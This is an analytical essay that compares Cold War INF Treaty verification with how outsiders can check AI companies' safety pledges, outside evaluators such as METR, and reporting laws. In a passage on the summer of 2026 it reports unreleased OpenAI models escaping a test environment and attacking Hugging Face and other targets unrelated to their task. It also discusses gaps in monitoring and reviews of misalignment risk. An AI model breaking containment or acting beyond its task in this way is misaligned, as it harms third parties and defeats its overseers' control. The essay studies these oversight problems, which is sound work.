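The missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty were harder to count by satellite because they were smaller than the ones in silos and sat on vehicles that could move at night. Satellite counts were not enough to establish that all the missiles were gone, so an agreement needed inspectors.

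In November 1981 the United States proposed to eliminate all intermediate-range missiles. According to Perkovich, one motive was to win support in Congress for new weapons by appearing to seek arms control. The United States also proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time.

The Soviet Union refused the American inspection proposal because it feared that inspectors would learn about its other weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials then examined what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States under the same rules, including stealth technology, radars and industrial processes. Policymakers concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, and the CIA even recommended doing without inspections.

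The United States later offered a much narrower plan, with intensive inspections at a single missile factory. A sensor at the gate would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a forbidden type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they thought the plan would detect enough to be worthwhile, and it put far fewer secrets at risk.

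The Soviet position changed too. After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, he and his colleagues decided that the armed forces were resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Inspectors might embarrass the generals but would do little to change the balance of power.

The treaty of December 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. It combined several checks:

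- **Declarations.** Each side listed its missiles and launchers and where it kept them.
- **Visits to declared sites.** Inspectors checked the lists at the start, watched the destruction and confirmed that closed sites stayed closed. Each side could also make a limited number of visits at short notice.
- **Factory monitoring.** American inspectors watched the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors watched one at Magna in Utah.

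By June 1991, under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, a total of 2,692. Crews blew them up, burned their engines, crushed them or launched them while inspectors from the other side watched. Inspectors could confirm directly that these missiles were destroyed, which is easier than confirming that no others were hidden.

The lists left out some missiles. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it had SS-23s, one of the banned Soviet types. The Soviet Union had also supplied some to Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, and it argued that the missiles did not belong on its list because it had handed them over before signing the treaty. Inspectors working from the declarations had not found them. The disclosure came after the East German government changed, much as Russia's admission about biological weapons came after the Soviet Union fell.

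The INF Treaty is good evidence that a well-chosen check can replace wide access, though it is less clear how much of the treaty's success came from the inspections. Gorbachev wanted to end an expensive arms race, and US-Soviet relations improved quickly while the missiles were being destroyed. A less willing Soviet government might have rejected even the narrower plan, or exploited gaps in it that American officials knew about.

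### The disputed missile and the end of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty's bans were permanent, but its inspections ended in 2001 as planned. By 2008, according to American officials, Russia had begun testing the 9M729, a new ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of violating the treaty in 2014. By 2017, American officials said Russia had put the missile into service.

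Range is hard to observe because a missile can be flown over less than its full range. The INF Treaty also allowed tests beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. In November 2018 Dan Coats, then the American director of national intelligence, said he thought Russia had exploited this by testing the same missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher and over a shorter distance from a mobile one. Each test could look legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

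Russia denied the accusation and said the missile could fly no more than 480 km. In January 2019 it showed the missile's launch tube to foreign officials and journalists, but the United States and its main allies stayed away. The display could not have settled the question, because observers could not tell from a stationary tube how much fuel the missile carried or how far it would fly.

The United States had its own reason for withholding evidence. Coe and Vaynman note that a state that reveals how it detected one violation may make the next harder to detect. American officials did not publicly name the missile until 2017, three years after they first accused Russia in public. Other governments had to decide how far to trust the United States, and Russia could say it had seen no proof.

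Russia also accused the United States of deploying missile-defence launchers in Romania that could fire banned cruise missiles, which the United States denied. This dispute, too, was about what a piece of equipment could do, and outsiders could not resolve it from photographs.

The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019 and about two weeks later tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty had banned. The official reason for leaving was Russia's breach, but the treaty was also under pressure because it bound only the United States and the successors of the Soviet Union, while China was free to build such missiles. Perkovich suggests that Russia may have cheated because it thought the military balance had shifted against it since 1987.

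The case shows that intelligence agencies can detect a serious breach without inspectors, but detection may not be enough to restore compliance. Longer inspections might not have saved the treaty, because the inspectors had watched the factory at Votkinsk and a different manufacturer made the 9M729.

*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses the February 2026 expiry of New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear weapons. Russia had already suspended its part in the treaty's inspections and data exchanges in 2023. Talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026).

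## AI companies' pledges and their unreleased models

An AI company can rewrite its safety policy without asking a rival or a government, whereas neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could rewrite the INF Treaty alone. The company also runs most of the tests that determine when its policy applies.

### The original case for if-then commitments

In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky argues for threshold pledges, which he calls if-then commitments. He had helped develop the idea the year before. His main example is a model that could advise a would-be terrorist as well as a human weapons expert could.

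The developer first chooses a "tripwire", the capability that triggers the promise. In the example, the tripwire is the ability to give somebody with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no special expertise, perhaps a 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer with such a model may offer it only in ways that stop determined users from getting this advice, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. If the developer cannot do both, it should not release the model or even keep it.

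People who disagree about the danger can sign the same pledge to take precautions if a model gains a certain capability. Signers who expect that capability soon get the precautions they want, while the pledge requires little beyond paying for tests if, as other signers expect, the capability never arrives.

Karnofsky also explains why it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed a tripwire. The ideal experiment would test whether novices could build a weapon with the model's help, but nobody can safely run it. Developers instead mostly use easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these tasks is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but passing them doesn't show that a model is one.

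Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He saw them as prototypes for regulation, backed eventually by outside auditors. He suggested that until then, a company could include an escape clause that applied if somebody who ignored such commitments was close to building a more capable model.

### Who decides that a threshold has been reached

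OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) both follow the if-then pattern, though Anthropic now promises much less about what it will do if the condition is met. The table compares these two versions.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | OpenAI, with approval from its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own leaders | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, with the board's approval |
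| Who tests | Staff, plus outsiders if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available | Staff, plus outsiders "as appropriate" |
| Who declares a threshold reached | The advisory group, which then makes recommendations to the company's leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who may change the rule | OpenAI | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors |

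People inside the company make nearly every decision in the table and also judge whether the precautions are good enough. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its own leaders decide what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it sets no level of assurance.

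Even a sincere developer can fail to notice that its model has crossed a threshold it set, because tests can understate what a model can do. OpenAI therefore treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities.

### When a rival moves first

OpenAI's framework contains a milder form of Karnofsky's escape clause. If another company develops or releases a system that crosses one of the framework's upper thresholds without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

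According to Fortune (2025), this clause drew criticism when OpenAI published the framework. One weakness is that the minimum level of safeguards depends on the rival's. If the rival has almost none, OpenAI could remain more protective with very few. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI also judges whether that condition is met.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a high-risk AI system without comparable protections, although the company's public summary mentions only releases. Secrecy makes this clause harder to use, because OpenAI would struggle to confirm what a rival's internal model could do. Without that confirmation, OpenAI's ordinary safeguards stay in force.

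### Anthropic's 2026 revision

In its first policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer). In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the promise to pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the change the policy's most significant update yet.

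Anthropic (2026) published its reasons. It said the old policy had worked at the lower levels, where it pushed staff to build better filters against requests for help with weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But the company gave three reasons why the higher levels would not work:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.
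- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act. It found that they had become more interested in competitiveness and growth.
- **Requirements beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND had described the security needed against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. It also argues that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

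In the biology example, the delay in detecting capabilities occurred inside the company. Anthropic had full access to its own models, but it learned what they could do too late for the findings to apply to its latest model. Outsiders would have learned this even later.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own. It publishes safety goals and grades its progress toward them, but the goals are "not hard commitments". It also promises to report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

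A promise to delay survives in an appendix, but it now depends on what Anthropic knows about its competitors.

| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary |
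| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A highly capable model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The threshold is met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic said in a November 2026 securities filing that it had met this threshold, so the promises no longer concern a distant future.

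Neither promise to delay applies if one competitor is close behind and careless, or if Anthropic cannot tell whether one is. Suppose Anthropic has four competitors and is 90% sure that each is far from a highly capable model. If those judgements are independent, it is only about 66% sure that all four are, which is too low to count as clear evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

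Hidden capabilities therefore affect the two companies' pledges in opposite ways. OpenAI's safeguards apply unless it can confirm that a rival has moved first, so a rival's secrecy tends to keep them in place. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only when it has good evidence about its competitors, so their secrecy tends to prevent the promises from taking effect. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, but that promise is almost impossible to break because it requires only consideration.

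Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that Anthropic itself found reasonable. But he gave it credit for saying so, because he thought abandoning a commitment openly showed more integrity than breaking it silently later or changing it just before a release.

### What a scorecard can measure

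Companies made promises to governments before most of these policies existed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al.) scores 16 companies using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies scored lowest on their promise to protect the weights of unreleased models from theft. They averaged 17% on it, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

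Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had made public. A company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it scores zero, just like a company with no security, and either could raise its score by publishing more. The results are good evidence that companies have not shown they keep their promises, but much weaker evidence that they have broken them.

Disclosure is also most awkward for the promise to secure model weights, because describing a company's defences in detail would help thieves too. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify. For security, this probably means showing the details to an inspector and publishing only the inspector's conclusion.

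### Models the public hears about late

When Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it was withholding Claude Mythos Preview, it also started Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the software flaws the model had found, according to Ding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

The software's maintainers could check whether the reported flaws were real, so the evidence for the model's ability did not consist only of Anthropic's own claim. Anthropic's motive for holding the model back was much harder to check, because the decision brought publicity as well as a safety benefit. A company that cared only about publicity might have made the same announcement.

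Anthropic's policy does not seem to have required the decision. None of the four capability thresholds in the July 2026 version concerns finding software flaws, and the list of changes since April does not mention removing one that did. To its credit, Anthropic showed more restraint than it had pledged, but anyone relying on the written thresholds would have been watching for other dangers. Karnofsky had warned that the risks companies prepared for might not turn out to be the most important ones.

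The policy requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than the models it has already reported on. The requirement covers risks from the automation of research and from sabotage by a model with harmful aims. The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, so the full detection lag also includes the time it takes to decide. Anthropic need not report an internal model that it considers only slightly riskier than its predecessors.

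OpenAI's framework requires the company to test some systems that it uses only internally, but OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments". The company's own account of the summer of 2026 shows that a lot can happen before a release.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the breach to an unreleased model. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that a different unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

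If a model is Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards and security controls. On 7 August OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models meant for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

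OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* accompanied the launch of GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level.

Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt, because they do not know when Astra crossed the Critical threshold or what standard OpenAI's controls had to meet. If Astra became Critical only when OpenAI was ready to say so, the safeguards were in place and OpenAI did not have to halt. If Astra had already crossed the threshold by 7 August, some development continued while OpenAI was still strengthening the safeguards. OpenAI could reply that it had specified the necessary controls by then and allowed only work that met them.

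In 2025, OpenAI also expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, it was still rewriting the framework, although Astra may already have reached that level.

These disclosures were more candid than the framework required, and some were embarrassing. OpenAI revealed that its monitoring had focused on internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools, so its staff could have missed bad behaviour. The expanded system uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models does, which gives a company under commercial pressure a reason to watch its models less closely.

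Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Four days before OpenAI described the pause, Anthropic had said its most capable models didn't need one if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Both companies could have been right, since their models and safeguards differed. But the public had little basis for comparing them, at least until METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's reasoning that October.

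### Breach, revision and unverifiable compliance

Outsiders can prove a breach only when the promise is clear and they can see conduct that contradicts it, as they could with the Krasnoyarsk radar. None of the episodes above meets that standard.

Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause was lawful in the sense that the policy was voluntary and the company had always described it as a "living document". But people who had relied on the promise, such as an employee who joined because of it or an official who saw less need for regulation, lost something and had no say in the change.

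Outsiders cannot verify whether OpenAI is complying with its promise to halt at the Critical threshold. They also cannot tell whether most of the companies that scored zero for weight security are doing what they promised.

Treating all of these as broken promises would lead to more false accusations and so weaken deterrence. If critics punish an open revision as harshly as a secret breach, companies will be tempted to keep the old wording and quietly ignore it. But if critics excuse every suspected breach they cannot prove, a company that hides its models well can break its pledges without being punished.

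The companies have a reasonable case for keeping their policies flexible. Nobody had written such a policy before 2023, and Karnofsky expected many early tests and precautions to look ill-conceived within a year or two. Anthropic found that testing every three months led staff to test often instead of thoroughly, so in 2024 it extended the interval to six months. It also decided that an early threshold for models able to copy themselves and survive on their own was too low to justify stricter safeguards, so it used the threshold to trigger further tests instead. A company that could not correct such mistakes would waste effort on the wrong precautions, and might refuse to make detailed promises at all.

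A company can make the same change to a promise whether it has learned from experience or wants to escape a burdensome commitment. In May 2025 Anthropic began applying stronger protections against theft to some of its models. That same month it narrowed the standard for those protections to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Anthropic explained that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people misusing a model, and that few employees would be capable of stealing one. This may well be correct, but outsiders have reason to be wary of the timing, because under Kydland and Prescott's argument a promise will look mistaken to whoever made it just when it becomes hard to keep.

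Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, a few months before declaring that the threshold had been met. The July version clarifies that steady overall progress does not count as crossing the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic says the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize", which is plausible because nobody has measured such a thing before.

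Anthropic's policy requires it to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so a weaker rule can apply on the day the public first reads it. A company could apply stricter rules at once but delay weaker ones by, say, six months, and still keep most of its flexibility. It could still correct a badly drawn threshold, but not in time to excuse a model that had just crossed it.

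## Outside evaluators, audits and reporting laws

Anthropic's model descriptions and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." Ball (2026) singled out this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Amodei's answer was to let outsiders work inside the company and publish what they found.

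### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of such agents could take over the entire internet.

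His plan has three steps. First, every leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step of Amodei's plan. The evaluators would check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control. Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace", but his plan left that to the second and third steps, which depend on rivals and governments.

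Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI the same day. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him as offering outside researchers "employee level" access.

On 18 September, Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would test its models and safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported on 15 October that METR, a non-profit evaluator, had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees got workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

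### METR's October review

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, dated August 2026, assessed the models the company had on 15 July, including an unreleased one identified only as "Model 2". METR published two reviews of the report that autumn, each covering a different section.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considers whether models with harmful aims of their own could cause a catastrophe. METR agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced the new access, and the reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report.

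They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do much harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples left out of the public version.

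A finding of low risk that depends on models having limited capabilities goes out of date as they improve. The review could reassure people about the July models but gave them little reason to feel safe about the next ones.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. But even an unused veto makes published reviews less informative, because readers cannot be sure that a company would have allowed a more damaging review to appear.

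### The November estimate

For METR's next, more detailed study, staff equal to about two and a half full-time people examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

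METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number.

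| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The figure for all developers may be lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

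METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but considered this very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

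Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the kinds of evidence affected. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

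The same access let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that it was "plausible" the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

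The difference mattered because doubling the pace of progress can meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey.

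On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said the decision was "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because an expected speed-up is enough, and acting on a forecast is sensible if measurement takes months. But the declaration did not settle whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold, which was the question METR had raised.

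### Whether the acceleration broke a pledge

ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted METR's estimate with Amodei's call to slow down. The contrast is fair, but the acceleration did not break Anthropic's September pledge to admit evaluators, which did not commit the company to slowing down alone.

METR's estimate also covers about 13 months from October 2025, and only the last seven weeks or so came after the essay. If Anthropic had slowed down sharply in late September, the estimate would have changed little. Crossing the threshold did not automatically require a pause either, because Anthropic's promises to delay depend on what it knows about its competitors.

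The redactions are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's promise to allow publication without editorial control. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, so Anthropic kept the promise if "editorial control" means changing what evaluators conclude. But an ordinary reader of the September announcement would probably have expected evaluators to be able to publish their main evidence too. By that standard Anthropic fell short, although METR's study had begun a month before the promise. The promise is too vague for anyone to prove a breach, and Anthropic could have avoided the dispute by listing in September the kinds of information it meant to withhold.

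On 30 November, Amodei (2026) made a more specific pacing pledge in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He also proposed a law requiring all leading developers to observe a similar wait of 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic is also delaying pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

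These promises include numbers, but outsiders still cannot check them. Outsiders do not know when Anthropic finishes training an internal model, so they cannot count 14 days from that date, and they never saw the original schedule for the next model. An embedded evaluator could check both from internal records. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier, so an evaluator would need to see the models the company had judged exempt.

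Critics of the November pledge mostly objected that it was too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines that dangerous levels of capability might be six generations of models away. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. If he is right, Anthropic could keep its pledge and still provide little safety.

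### OpenAI's pilot and the three dismissals

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for what it called a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. NPR also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's offer.

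OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments it had signed at the end of September, and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that OpenAI was retreating to the weaker commitment, though he hoped the pilot would lead to more. Altman set no date for full access, so OpenAI can still say it is on the way to keeping his promise, but this becomes less convincing the longer the pilot continues in its present form.

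Evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

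The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company needs to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, but it could use the same rules to punish those who are too frank with an evaluator. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, other employees now have reason to be cautious. A written list of what staff may tell evaluators, agreed with the evaluators in advance, would protect honest employees and make a real leak easier to prove.

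### What the evaluators can see and change

The table compares METR's two studies of Anthropic with the embedded team that started work in October.

| | October review | November assessment | Embedded team |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do they see? | The internal risk report | Internal data, the private report and staff, but not the unreleased models themselves | Internal tools, with access like an employee's |
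| How soon does the public hear? | 97 days after the report's cut-off date | A week after an 11-week study | No fixed interval, though the team can watch events as they happen |
| Who pays? | AI companies provide METR with tokens, the units of model use | METR took no fee but received free tokens | Anthropic provides workspace and equipment |
| What may they publish? | Anything Anthropic did not veto or redact | Their conclusions, without most of the key evidence | Their results, subject to some redactions |
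| What follows a bad finding? | Nothing automatic | Nothing automatic | Nothing automatic |

Access improved from one study to the next, but the findings still reached the public late. METR's finding that Anthropic might have crossed its threshold was about the models Anthropic had on 15 July, and it was published 113 days later. If progress was twice as fast as before, those 113 days could have brought as many advances as about 226 days at the old rate. Rivals relying on METR's reports to keep a mutual pacing pledge would need the delay to stay below L*, the longest detection lag such a pledge can survive. An embedded team could report much sooner, but only if its terms allow it to publish urgent findings without waiting for a full study.

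None of these arrangements obliges Anthropic to act on what evaluators find. METR can embarrass the company, and investors or legislators may respond, but METR cannot stop a training run. In terms of the detection condition, evaluators raise the chance of detection but leave the penalty to others. An agreement could change that by specifying a consequence in advance, such as delaying a release until the company has publicly answered the evaluator.

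### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, promising to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord uses "super intelligence" as a name for all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported the timetable that the White House announced on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

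Companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. They can also promise to hire an auditor without committing to let the auditor examine unreleased models or to publish the results. OpenAI could describe its restricted pilot as meeting the Accord partly because these terms were general.

The Accord is voluntary, so companies that miss the deadline won't be fined, though the government could still pressure them in other ways, such as when it awards contracts. Unlike most safety pledges, the promise to hire an auditor by a set date is easy to check, because on 1 January anybody will be able to ask the six companies who their auditors are.

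### Reporting laws in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, so a promise in the framework becomes a legal duty. But a company may later weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

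SB 53 is unusual in covering models the public has never seen. A company must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, so they resemble the confidential reports in Ding's model.

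The law also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not list outside evaluators. An employee who takes the same concern to METR may need to rely on the company's own rules for protection, and the dispute at OpenAI arose over such rules.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it closely follows California's law, including the requirement to summarize risks from internal use. Companies must send these summaries to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They must also report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days and requires a report within 24 hours only if people are in imminent danger. An earlier version of the bill would have banned releasing models that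 posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories must assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life and report to the EU's AI Office by the time they put the model on the European market. They must also use independent external evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anybody qualified.

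The EU rules are weaker for models that stay inside the company. The act's duties mainly apply to models that a developer puts on the market, and its preamble excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. A developer planning a European release must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a computing threshold, which may be well before release. But a developer that keeps its best model for its own research could argue that the rules do not apply.

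| | Duties concerning internal models | Who sees the reports | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | An outside auditor, with access to internal models left open | No general duty to publish | None, as it is voluntary |
| SB 53 | Manage risks from internal use and send regular summaries | State emergency office | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | New state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
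| EU code and AI Act | Assess risks during development of models meant for the market | EU AI Office, with some published summaries | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

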